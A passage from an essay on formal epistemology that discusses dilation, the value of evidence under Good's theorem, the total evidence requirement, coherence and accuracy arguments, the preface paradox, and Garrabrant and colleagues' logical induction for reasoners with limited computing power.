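People who represent ignorance by a range of probabilities face a different problem. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but you have no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it at random. The probability of black is exactly 0.5. If you then learn which urn was chosen, the probability widens to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was. Philosophers call this widening dilation.

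Suppose you can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before you learn which urn it is, the bet has an expected value of 1. Afterwards, its expected value lies anywhere between −1 and 3. If you always choose the option with the best worst case, you will then refuse the bet and get 0. If you foresee this, you would pay any amount below 1 not to be told which urn it is.

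Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and they prefer a more permissive decision rule, which never requires such a payment but sometimes allows it. *Demystifying Dilation*, by Pedersen and Wheeler, shows that dilation can't occur if the two events are known to be independent. In the urn example, the colour may depend heavily on the urn, but you don't know in which direction. That makes dilation less mysterious, but someone who uses ranges of probabilities still has to choose a decision rule with care. A reasoner who assigned a single probability to each possible division of the marbles, with no bias between the urns, would stay at 0.5 and lose nothing by learning the urn.

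### How the evidence was selected

Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If you ask its owner for the colour, he will say "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

If you condition only on the content of his answer, teal has a probability of 1/2 whichever answer he gives, so you always take the bet. But the handkerchief is teal in only a third of cases, and you lose 1/3 on average. You would have done better not to ask, since without an answer you would refuse the bet and get 0.

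If you know the owner's habits, the total evidence requirement removes the problem. Your evidence includes the fact that he said "teal or ochre", which he says only when the handkerchief is ochre. If you condition on what he said, you refuse the bet after "teal or ochre" and take it after "rose or teal". You now gain 1/3 on average, so the question is worth asking. Schwarz makes the same point about the crime novel, where the reader learns the plot and also learns that they now know it.

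This remedy isn't always available. Ahmed and Salow consider an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. You can judge its position only to within one step, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three numbers are even, so you will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the number is even. That ticket loses, because 53 is odd. When the hand is at an even number, you will bet on odd for the same reason, so you buy a losing ticket after every look.

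Good's proof assumes that exactly one of the possible results is true, as with the columns of the doctor's table, but the possible results of looking at the clock overlap. You can't fix this by conditioning on the fact that you learned "52, 53 or 54", because you can't tell that this was exactly what you learned. If you could, you would know the hand was at 53. Some philosophers deny that a person can have evidence without knowing what it is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle that dispute, but they argue that Good's theorem can't be a platitude if it depends on how the dispute is settled.

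### When disregard is arbitrary

Jaynes prohibited his robot only from ignoring evidence *arbitrarily*. The clearest case is discarding a report because it is unwelcome. For example, a different doctor might be convinced that her patient is ill, say she is keeping an open mind with a probability of 0.3, and throw away every negative result.

If she used all the results, her probability would rise to 0.632 in 38% of cases and fall to 0.097 in 62%, for an average of 0.3, her starting probability. By the law of total probability, this holds for any evidence, so nobody who conditions properly can expect evidence to move their probability in a particular direction. If she discards the negative results and stays at 0.3 in those cases, her average rises to about 0.43, although only 30% of such patients are ill.

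Disregarding evidence seems arbitrary if the reasoner leaves it out because of the conclusion it supports, and then treats the rest as if it were all the evidence. Deciding in advance what to ignore isn't enough to prevent this. Someone who resolves never to read his critics has a fixed rule, but he can predict which way it will push his beliefs.

Good's theorem alone doesn't show that people are irrational to avoid evidence that would hurt them. Pettigrew discusses a man called Jon who has built his identity around denying that humans are changing the climate. Losing the belief would cause him anguish and cut him off from his friends. By his own values, the evidence would harm him, so the theorem doesn't apply, and avoiding the evidence may well maximise his expected utility. Pettigrew answers that we can criticise the values themselves. Jaynes's requirement has no exception for evidence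 that hurts, so if Jon already has the evidence, he violates the requirement by ignoring it, however much he gains.

In a blinded drug trial, the people who assess patients' symptoms don't know who received the drug. That information is relevant, but an assessor who expects the drug to work may see improvements that aren't there. Good assumed a reasoner who conditions correctly on evidence, and blinding is useful where people don't. The organisers withhold the information for all patients before anyone knows the results, and the statisticians restore it when they compare the two groups, so the final conclusion can still use all the evidence.

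A court may exclude a confession that the police obtained by threats, even if it is probably true, to discourage the police from making threats. The judge should still take account of the confession in her private belief about the defendant's guilt. She can believe the defendant is guilty and still rule that the admissible evidence doesn't prove it, because the verdict concerns only what that stated part of the evidence shows. It would be arbitrary to exclude confessions only when they hurt the side she favoured, or to cite the acquittal later as if it rested on everything known.

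Hiring is harder to classify. If the factory can't measure strength well, sex still carries information about it, and Schurz accepts that using sex would raise the expected quality of the person hired. It would also mean rejecting some strong women in favour of weaker men. A factory can openly leave sex out for this reason, as a court does, but it gives up some accuracy for fairness. Schurz doubts that choosing at random would be any fairer, since it would usually pass over the better candidate more often. He recommends collecting more information about the abilities themselves.

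Ending a search leaves out nothing the reasoner already has, so it isn't disregard of evidence in Jaynes's sense. Someone who decides in advance to stop after twenty reports knows less than someone who reads forty, but that rule doesn't favour either conclusion. Good's theorem gives a reason to continue only while the expected benefit outweighs the time and other resources the search takes.

A Bayesian can even decide when to stop based on the results so far. Suppose one person plans to toss a coin from the bag ten times, another plans to stop at the second tails, and both get the same sequence of eight heads and two tails. The plan doesn't change how likely either kind of coin is to produce that sequence, so both people end with the same odds. The plan does matter if they don't use everything they saw. It also matters in statistical methods based on how often a procedure would give misleading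 results, because stopping at a convenient moment changes that frequency. A rule fixed in advance also helps people who would otherwise search until they found something that agreed with them and forget the rest.

### Ignoring evidence and missing what it implies

A person can take all the evidence into account and still fail to draw the conclusion it supports. Pettigrew discusses the case of Jane, who knows that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west and that Park Avenue is parallel to it. She hasn't put the two facts together, so she is unsure which way Park Avenue runs.

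Jane still remembers both facts and would state them if asked. Together they imply that Park Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, so she should give that conclusion a probability of 1 given both facts, but she gives it a lower one. She therefore violates the rules of probability, not the total evidence requirement. Someone who remembered only the fact about Madison Avenue could be just as unsure without making a logical error.

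Failing to draw an inference from known facts can look the same to an observer as setting a fact aside. Reminding Jane of both facts may not help, but showing her the inference will, whereas a person who has set a fact aside needs the reminder. Experiments on language models that leave evidence unused also have to distinguish these two faults.

A third fault is to misjudge how reliable the evidence is. In a case Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Mona Simion, a woman who knows Glasgow well tells George that the central station is to the right, but he doesn't believe her because he thinks women are untrustworthy. Pettigrew argues that George could be conditioning correctly on what she said, rather than ignoring it, from a starting belief that makes her word almost worthless. The fault would then be in that starting belief. But George may have formed that belief by remembering every time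 a woman gave him wrong directions and forgetting the times she was right, in which case he ignored evidence earlier.

Pettigrew suggests treating a step of reasoning like a piece of evidence. Before Jane makes the inference, she can give some probability to the avenues being parallel but running in different directions. That is impossible, and thinking it through rules it out as an observation would. A reasoner can weigh the value of thinking against the time and computing power it takes, just as it would for a test. If Jane has to cut a pane of glass in the next minute, she may have no time to work out which way Park Avenue runs, and no reasoner with limited computing power can draw every consequence of what it knows.

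## How these requirements differ from ordinary rationality

A reasoner can meet several familiar standards of rationality and still violate path independence or the total evidence requirement. If Jane has to cut the glass at once and guesses which way Park Avenue runs, most people would call her rational, even though her uncertainty violates the rules of probability. The word "rational" has many uses, and the philosopher John Broome, in *Rationality*, mentions people, beliefs, acts, conversations and traffic schemes among the things that can be rational.

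### Five familiar standards

People often call someone rational for choosing good means to their ends, but Jaynes's requirements apply only to what a person believes. Suppose a swimmer races better when she feels confident, so she puts her rivals' times out of her mind and becomes sure that she will win. This may be a good means to her end, but it violates the total evidence requirement. Someone can also meet Jaynes's requirements and still fail to intend the means to her end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on her bike. Her fault is in what she intends, and her beliefs may all fit her evidence and agree along every path.

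A second standard is to believe what one's reasons support. Ali, another of the encyclopedia's characters, believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't. If he comes to believe that he can fly, his beliefs become consistent, and every valid path from them leads to the conclusion that he can fly. But he still has no good reason to think that he is Superman.

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people have too little time and computing power to find the best option, so they sensibly settle for one that is good enough. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied simple rules that ignore most of the available information and often predict about as well as complicated ones. In one of his rules, a person compares two options clue by clue, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first clue that separates them.

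Suppose a quiz contestant uses a rule of this kind to judge which of three towns is the largest. She compares them two at a time, asking first which has a cathedral, then which has an airport, then which has a professional football team. She skips a clue unless she knows the answer for both towns.

| | Cathedral | Airport | Football team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | yes | no | unknown |
| Brill | unknown | yes | no |
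| Colne | no | unknown | yes |

A quiz contestant with ten seconds to answer judges Arden larger than Colne because it has a cathedral, Brill larger than Arden because it has an airport, and Colne larger than Brill because it has a football team. If she compares two towns and then compares the winner with the third, each town wins under one of the three possible orders. Her rule may be excellent for answering in ten seconds, but it violates path independence. Jaynes's robot would give the same answer in every order, though it might not finish before the quiz ended.

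Calibration means that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. In the earlier example of the cloudy mornings, it rained on 20 days out of 100, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.2 every morning is perfectly calibrated. But if she can see the sky, she is ignoring relevant evidence, because the probability of rain is 0.5 on cloudy mornings and 0 on clear ones.

A calibrated forecaster can also violate path independence. Suppose a telephone weather service always gives a probability of 0.2 when callers ask whether the day will be wet, but checks the clouds and gives 0.5 or 0 when they ask whether it will rain. Rain follows 20% of the 0.2 answers, half of the 0.5 answers and none of the 0 answers, so every number is calibrated. But on a cloudy morning, callers get either 0.2 or 0.5 depending on how they word the same question. Conversely, a traveller whose only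 evidence about a city's climate is an outdated guidebook can reason consistently from everything she knows and still be badly calibrated until she has seen some of the city's weather.

Everyday standards of reasonableness are stricter than Jaynes's in some ways and looser in others. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may know the odds exactly and value the thrill more than the money. He would then violate neither requirement, but hardly anyone would call him reasonable. Most people would forgive a patient who thinks an operation is more dangerous after hearing how many people die than after hearing how many survive, though this violates path independence. People also allow each other time to adjust, which philosophers call "rational delay". Someone who learns that a shop closes early needs a moment to revise everything that depended on the old closing time.

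### Fitting together and responding to reasons

Many philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's beliefs, intentions and other attitudes fit together, from substantive rationality, which concerns how well the person responds to reasons. For beliefs, those reasons are usually evidence. Philosophers often call structural rationality "coherence", which here covers more than the coherence of probabilities.

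We can recognise a structural fault without knowing anything about the person's situation. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate, but also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but they can agree that the two are inconsistent. But nobody can judge whether a plan to go to medical school is substantively rational without knowing what information the person has about the costs and the chances of success.

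By this test, path independence is a structural requirement. If a weather service uses the same data but gives rain a probability of 0.7 in one conversation and 0.4 in another, we can tell that something is wrong without looking at the data, though not which number should change. This resembles what philosophers call a "wide-scope" requirement, which prohibits a combination of attitudes but leaves open how to fix it. Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, can either accept that he can fly or stop believing that he is Superman. On a "narrow-scope" reading, those two beliefs would require him to believe that he can fly, even though the first is a delusion.

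The total evidence requirement is mainly substantive, because we can't see what is wrong with the machine that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 until we know about the tosses it ignored. This classification matches Jaynes's division between "structural" and "interface" conditions.

Ignoring a fact one is certain of can also make one's probabilities incoherent, as in the barometer example, so the requirement is not purely substantive. Someone who holds a belief while admitting that the evidence doesn't support it has a similar conflict. Using all the evidence also doesn't guarantee substantive rationality. A baseball fan may consider everything she knows about today's game and still be too sure that the Orioles will win, because she overestimates how strongly the evidence favours them.

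Philosophers disagree about whether both kinds count as rationality. Broome counts only the structural kind. In his best-known example, Lois is about to eat a piece of fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she doesn't know about it, so she isn't irrational if she eats it. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, while reasons can lie outside it. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it concerns only the reasons a person's evidence makes available. Jaynes's requirement is also limited to the evidence the reasoner has, so Lois doesn't violate it.

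Alex Worsnip accepts both structural and substantive rationality. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction between coherence and reasonableness. In *Eliminations and Reductions I*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Worsnip opposes attempts to eliminate structural rationality or reduce it to substantive rationality.

Some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, have tried to explain structural rationality in terms of reasons. In Benjamin Kiesewetter's version, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if at least one of them must lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. For example, no evidence could adequately support both the belief that it will rain and the belief that it won't.

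The main objection is that each attitude may be acceptable even though the combination isn't. Suppose a person's evidence is vague enough to permit a probability of either 0.60 or 0.61 for rain, and therefore either 0.40 or 0.39 for a dry day. Then 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for a dry day are each permissible, but they add up to 1.01. A strict follower of Jaynes could reply that a state of knowledge permits only one number, but the disputes over how to represent ignorance show that his rules often fail to produce it. Path independence is therefore a useful separate requirement wherever the evidence permits more than one probability.

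### The preface paradox

Consistency and evidence seem to conflict when an author admits to mistakes. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, noticed that some authors don't merely accept responsibility for any errors in their books, but say that there are bound to be some. The puzzle has five steps:

1. The author believes each claim in her book, and each belief is rational.
2. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, which she had also believed to be correct. She therefore rationally believes that at least one claim in the new book is false.
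3. "At least one claim is false" means the same as "the claims are not all true".
4. Her beliefs therefore can't all be true together, and she knows this.
5. But it can't be rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be incompatible.

The first four steps describe a sensible person, and the fifth implies that she is irrational. Makinson tentatively proposed that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that she must change some of her beliefs to make the set rational. Williams (1987), in *The Preface Paradox Dissolved*, describes the discomfort as an apparent duty to give up beliefs that one has a right to keep.

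*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) defends a compromise in which a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements unless she knows it is inconsistent. This excuses a mathematician who hasn't noticed a hidden contradiction, but not the author in the preface paradox. David Christensen thinks the author is rational as she is. John MacFarlane sees a conflict between the two kinds of rationality, because her evidence supports beliefs that don't fit together. Worsnip denies that her beliefs have even a structural fault. Makinson himself came to accept, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and he gives criteria for when someone may keep them.

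Requiring the author to restore consistency would make her beliefs fit her evidence less well. She would have to either give up the belief in the preface, which would disregard her record of mistakes, or pick a claim in the book to give up without any particular evidence against it.

Degrees of belief remove the conflict. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, and the author gives each a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should give the preface claim, that at least one is false, a probability of about 0.95. All 301 probabilities are high and they are coherent, so Jaynes's robot would hold them all without contradiction.

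The paradox returns if the author has to decide which statements to believe outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a way of scoring such beliefs that goes back to Carl Hempel. A true belief earns *R* points, a false one loses *W* points, and suspending judgement scores zero. If a statement has probability *p*, believing it has an expected score of

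*pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*

This is positive if *p* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, and the author should believe all 300 claims and the preface. If three of the claims are false, she gets 298 − 27 = 271 points. She would get 270 without the preface belief, and she would lose 0.9 points on average for each claim she stopped believing.

Under the same scoring, someone who believes two incompatible statements gets at most 1 − 9 = −8 points, so suspending judgement on both would be better, whatever the facts. This argument works for up to nine statements that can't all be true, but fails from ten onwards, because nine true beliefs can make up for one false one. It therefore makes a good case against believing both that Tom will come to dinner and that he won't, but not against the author's 301 beliefs.

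She must instead give up the rule that a person who believes A and B separately may always believe "A and B". Makinson (2012) treats this rule as unreliable but partly defends it as a "lossy" one. If she applied it 299 times to combine her book's 300 well-supported claims, she would conclude that the book is free of errors, which has a probability of only 0.05. A reasoner that works with plain statements and doesn't keep track of how uncertain they are will make this mistake in any long argument.

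### Consequences nobody needs to draw

An unlimited number of conclusions follow logically from a single belief. From "it is raining", one can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people should not clutter their minds with such consequences. Broome therefore limits the requirement to consequences a person cares about, while others limit it to those the person is attending to.

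Jaynes's path independence doesn't conflict with Harman's point. It requires every valid way of reasoning to a conclusion to give the same result, but it doesn't require the robot to try them all or to ask every possible question. If nobody asks about the moon, the robot doesn't have to reason about it.

Path independence is stricter about contradictions that are hard to find. Some philosophers count inconsistent beliefs as irrational only if the person recognises the inconsistency, since finding it might take a long and difficult proof. But a reasoner violates path independence if two lines of reasoning lead it to different conclusions, even if no one has noticed. It may therefore violate the requirement without being to blame, and the practical question is how much effort to spend looking for such conflicts.

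### Does coherence matter in itself?

Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks what matters about beliefs is whether they are true. We normally decide what to believe by looking at the evidence, without asking which answer would best match our other beliefs, and Kolodny finds it fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake. Broome is convinced that we ought to be coherent, but he has not found a satisfactory argument for this.

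The accuracy-dominance argument, which James Joyce developed in 1998 from earlier mathematical work, accepts that truth is what matters and derives coherence from it. It measures the inaccuracy of a probability by its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The Brier score squares each distance and adds the results, so a lower score is better. (The encyclopedia uses the negative of this number.)

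Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails a probability of 0.6. These add up to 1.3, so we can subtract 0.15 from each to get the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45:

| Heads and tails | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is more accurate by 0.045 whichever way the coin lands. We can see why by drawing each pair as a point, with heads on one axis and tails on the other. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance to the truth. If a point lies off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends, by Pythagoras' theorem.

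The general theorem covers any finite set of propositions. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case, and no set is more accurate than a coherent one in every possible case. So someone with incoherent probabilities can know, before learning any facts, that a different set would have been more accurate.

The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. If we add the plain distances instead of their squares, 0.6 and 0.6 give a total of 1 however the coin lands, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. No other pair does better than 0.6 and 0.6 in both cases, so the argument fails. The theorem requires a score that is continuous and "strictly proper", which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to score best. Plain distance violates this condition. If a person thinks heads has a probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected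 distance of 0.42 for heads, but stating 1 gives 0.30. It's reasonable to reject a measure that rewards such exaggeration, but the argument then needs more than the idea that truth is good.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that a more accurate pair of probabilities may fit the evidence less well. Suppose the person who gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.6 knows that the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.7. Every pair that scores better than hers whether the coin lands heads or tails gives heads a probability other than 0.7. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 matches the known chance, but it scores 0.98 if the coin lands tails, which is worse than her 0.65.

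She knows the chance of heads, so she also knows that tails has a chance of 0.3. At those chances, her own pair has an average score of 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.51, while 0.7 and 0.3 has an average of 0.42. If she judges accuracy by the chances she knows, she should correct her probability for tails and keep the one for heads. The encyclopedia describes a theorem of this kind, which supports following known chances as well as being coherent. So the dominance argument shows that something is wrong with her numbers, but she needs the evidence to decide how to correct them. A badly chosen coherent pair can be less accurate than the pair she has now. If she switched to 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails and the coin landed heads, her score would rise from 0.45 to 1.62.

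Another difficulty arises when a person's beliefs affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether an event happens. If you give the event a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.1, the mind-reader makes it happen, and your inaccuracy score is 0.05. If you give the event any other probability above 0.5, the mind-reader prevents it. The pair 0.85 and 0.15 is more accurate than 0.8 and 0.1 whether or not the event happens, but if you adopt it, the mind-reader prevents the event and your score is 1.445. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew respond by restricting the argument to cases where one's beliefs don't influence the outcome. The argument then still applies to most predictions about weather or disease, but not to some forecasts that people act on, such as a prediction that a bank will fail.

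If this defence of coherence is right, Kolodny is partly right too, because coherence is then valuable only as a way to avoid needless inaccuracy. The defence also supports only the structural side of Jaynes's requirements. The machine that always gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each is coherent, so even after eight heads and two tails, no other pair of probabilities would be more accurate both if the next toss landed heads and if it landed tails. Giving heads 0.8 and tails 0.2, for example, would be less accurate if it landed tails. The argument for using the earlier tosses therefore has to rest on average accuracy, as in the versions of Good's theorem that apply to predictions.

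## What a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve

An average over possible cases is easy to compute for a coin toss, which has only two. In harder problems, a reasoner may need a lot of computing power to find out which cases are possible. Suppose a student with pencil and paper wants to know whether 1,000,000,007 is prime. She could settle the question by dividing the number by every prime up to its square root, but there are 3,401 of them. About one in eight numbers of this size that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime, so she starts with a probability of 0.12. She divides by 3 and finds a remainder, which raises the probability to 0.18. Dividing by 7 also leaves a remainder, which raises it to 0.21.

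The number is in fact prime. The student's probabilities are sensible for someone who hasn't finished checking, but they are incoherent.

### Certainty in every theorem

The rules of arithmetic imply that 1,000,000,007 is prime, so the number is prime in every possible case where 1 + 1 = 2. If A implies B, coherence requires B to be at least as probable as A. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the number is prime as that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same argument about a distant digit of π. The argument applies to every theorem, however long the proof, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of them all. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

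Garrabrant and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. A person may not know the input, which observation can resolve, or may know the input and the program but still need to think through the result. Bayes' rule describes only the first kind.

De Finetti's betting argument leads to the same requirement. A bookmaker who has done all the divisions can buy a ticket on "the number is prime" from the student for 12 cents and collect a dollar in every possible case, which is a Dutch book. A bookmaker who has secretly looked inside a sealed box can also be sure of winning, but this isn't a Dutch book, because the box could have held something else. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from Dutch books, because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to make one.

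Jaynes's robot couldn't validly reach the estimate of 0.12, because that estimate uses only the number's size and last digit. The student has no valid path that she can finish in time. Another philosopher, Ian Hacking, proposed a weaker rule, under which B must be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This rule permits the student's estimate, but it would equally permit a starting estimate of 0.99. A useful standard for limited reasoners has to distinguish good guesses from bad ones before they have a proof.

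### Checking many linked probabilities

Checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent can be hard even when each statement is easy to check on its own. Suppose a couple invite 50 guests to their wedding and assign probabilities to 200 statements such as "Ana comes or Bo stays away". About a million billion different combinations of guests could attend. The couple's probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over these combinations fits all 200 probabilities.

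This problem is NP-complete, a result that Dragonevskiy credits to George Georgakopoulos and colleagues in 1988 and Itamar Pitowsky in 1991. NP-complete means in part that a solution is quick to check. If any distribution fits the 200 probabilities, then so does one that gives weight to at most 201 of the combinations, and adding up those weights confirms the fit.

The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem with quickly checkable solutions. If the couple give all their statements a probability of 1, coherence reduces to logical consistency, which means that some guest list makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a list exists is called satisfiability, and computer scientists have known since the early 1970s how to rewrite every problem with quickly checkable solutions in this form.

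"Quick" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time test for coherence would therefore solve all these other problems in polynomial time too. Whether such a test exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, so NP-completeness doesn't imply that a test takes exponential time. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and many sets of probabilities that people use are easy to check.

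### Small groups of statements

A reasoner can instead check its probabilities in small groups. For any fixed group size, this takes time polynomial in the number of statements. A set of 100 statements has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which a computer can check in moments, but about 17 trillion groups of ten. Dragonevskiy arranges these checks in levels. At the lowest level, a bookmaker may bet only on pairs, such as a statement and its negation or one statement in two wordings. The next level adds groups of three, such as A, B and "A and B". The top level allows bets on all the statements together, which requires full coherence.

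Checks that cover only some of a reasoner's probabilities at a time can miss an inconsistency completely. Suppose nine colleagues sit at a round table and each votes yes or no. An observer gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the nine statements "these two neighbours vote differently". Any eight of these probabilities are coherent, because the eight statements could all be true together or all be false together. But votes can't alternate all the way round an odd number of seats, so at most eight of the nine statements are true. If a bookmaker sells the observer a €0.90 ticket on each statement that pays €1 if the statement is true, the bookmaker collects €8.10 and pays out at most €8.

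A reasoner still benefits from climbing only part of the ladder. Dragonevskiy shows that if a set of probabilities fails the checks on some rung, moving it to the nearest set that passes them improves its Brier score in every possible case. With three colleagues instead of nine, at most two of the three pairs can vote differently, so the nearest correction lowers each pair's probability of differing from 0.9 to 2/3. The Brier score then falls from 0.83 to 0.67 if two pairs differ, and from 2.43 to 1.33 if everyone votes alike. The geometric argument from the heads-and-tails example applies here too, and it doesn't require the corrected probabilities to be fully coherent.

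Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel's 2017 work on these graded benefits of approximate coherence supports treating coherence as a matter of degree, so that a reasoner that can't be fully coherent still has a reason to become more coherent. But a badly chosen correction can make its probabilities less accurate, as in the heads-and-tails example.

Small faults also add up over a long argument. Call 1 minus a statement's probability its uncertainty. Suppose an argument has *n* steps, each of which uses up to *m* extra premises with an uncertainty of at most *ε*, and the reasoner's probabilities violate the rule for each step by at most *δ*. Dragonevskiy proves that

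uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ uncertainty of the starting point + *n*(*mε* + *δ*)

If the starting point and every extra premise each have a probability of 0.99, each step uses one extra premise, and *δ* is 0.005, then the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.69 after 20 steps. After 66 steps, the formula guarantees nothing. A reasoner that is nearly coherent at each step can therefore rely on short arguments much more than on long ones.

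### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction, a method designed by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the student a probability for an unchecked number, which checking groups of statements doesn't do. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market.

Each logical statement has a share that, like one of the bookmaker's tickets, is worth a dollar if the statement is true. Every day, the reasoner publishes a list of share prices. In the background, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are computer programs that place orders to buy and sell based on the day's prices and all earlier ones. They may run for longer each day, but their running time on day n must be polynomial in n.

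A trader's net worth depends on which statements are true, so it is calculated for every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits what the prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit. For example, suppose the price of "1,000,000,007 is prime" stays at 12 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked $12, and from then on it gains 88 cents a day.

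A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that is an efficient program can exploit it. This condition is weaker than de Finetti's because it considers only efficient programs and allows them a limited profit.

A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would measure whether a statement is provable. In the trader's market, a statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute can keep a price above zero, and its price and that of its negation still add up to a dollar.

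A trader's orders must change gradually with the price. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" is true and a bargain at any price below 50 cents, but false and worthless at 50 cents or more. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If its orders change gradually, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does nothing.

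Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can always find suitable prices. Their algorithm has three parts:

1. It gives each trader a budget, and scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left.
2. It goes through a list of all the efficient traders, taking in one more each day, and adds their orders together as if they belonged to a single firm. The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can lose at most $2 on all the other traders while it keeps a fixed share of any one trader's gains. If any trader can exploit the market, so can the firm.
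3. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whichever statements are true. Because orders change gradually, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such prices exist.

The firm's total gain is therefore less than 50 cents + 25 cents + 12.5 cents and so on, a sum that never exceeds a dollar. Since the firm can't exploit the market, no trader can.

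The prices are compromises between the traders. Suppose that at a price of *p*, one trader in the firm wants 5 × (0.6 − *p*) shares of a statement and another wants 2.5 × (0.2 − *p*). Their orders cancel when *p* is about 0.47, so the reasoner gives the statement that probability.

### What the market learns

Many guarantees follow from the condition that no efficient trader can exploit the market. The proofs show that any lasting fault in the prices would let some trader do so. For example, every price settles down, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

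The final prices are also coherent. Theorems end at 1, statements that the prover can refute end at 0, and the rest obey the rules of probability. In the limit, a logical inductor therefore meets the coherence requirements for a logically omniscient reasoner. That alone isn't impressive, because a program could give everything a probability of 0 and change each theorem to 1 once it was proved.

Logical induction is distinctive because it learns patterns before proofs are found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to confirm it for the input *n* is to run the program, which may take billions of days. But the statements "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write down, and each is provable. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant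 and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The reasoner also learns how statements are related, so its probabilities become approximately coherent before it can tell which statements are true. For example, its probabilities for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will add up to nearly 1. If a series has exactly three true statements in every group of seven, the sum of its probabilities for each group will approach 3.

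When a reasoner can't find a better pattern, it should use frequencies, as the student did with prime numbers. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.1.

It can also handle statements about its own probabilities. For an endless series of statements like the one about its own price, its probabilities approach 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and vice versa. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

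### No guarantee for any particular day

All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day, or from any finite number of them. A logical inductor's answers on a given day are therefore not guaranteed to be coherent.

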